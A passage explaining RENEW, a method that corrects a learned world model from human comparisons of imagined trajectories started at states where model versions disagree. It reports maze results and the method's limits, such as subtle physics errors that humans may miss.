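When the person picks the trajectory to which the model assigns a lower probability, training raises that trajectory's probability relative to the other's. But one comparison carries little information. With randomly chosen trajectories, a model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match the accuracy it could get from 1,000 real transitions. *RENEW* therefore starts its imagined trajectories mostly from states where several versions of the model make different predictions. On mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting states were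 random.

These figures come from small environments where a program with access to the correct transitions made the choices. The repair tests measured prediction error and uncertainty, so it is still unknown how much a policy would gain from training in the repaired model. The method also targets obvious violations, such as objects passing through walls. A person could reject the robot's drive through the table at a glance, but would have more trouble noticing a wheel that grips a wet floor slightly too well.
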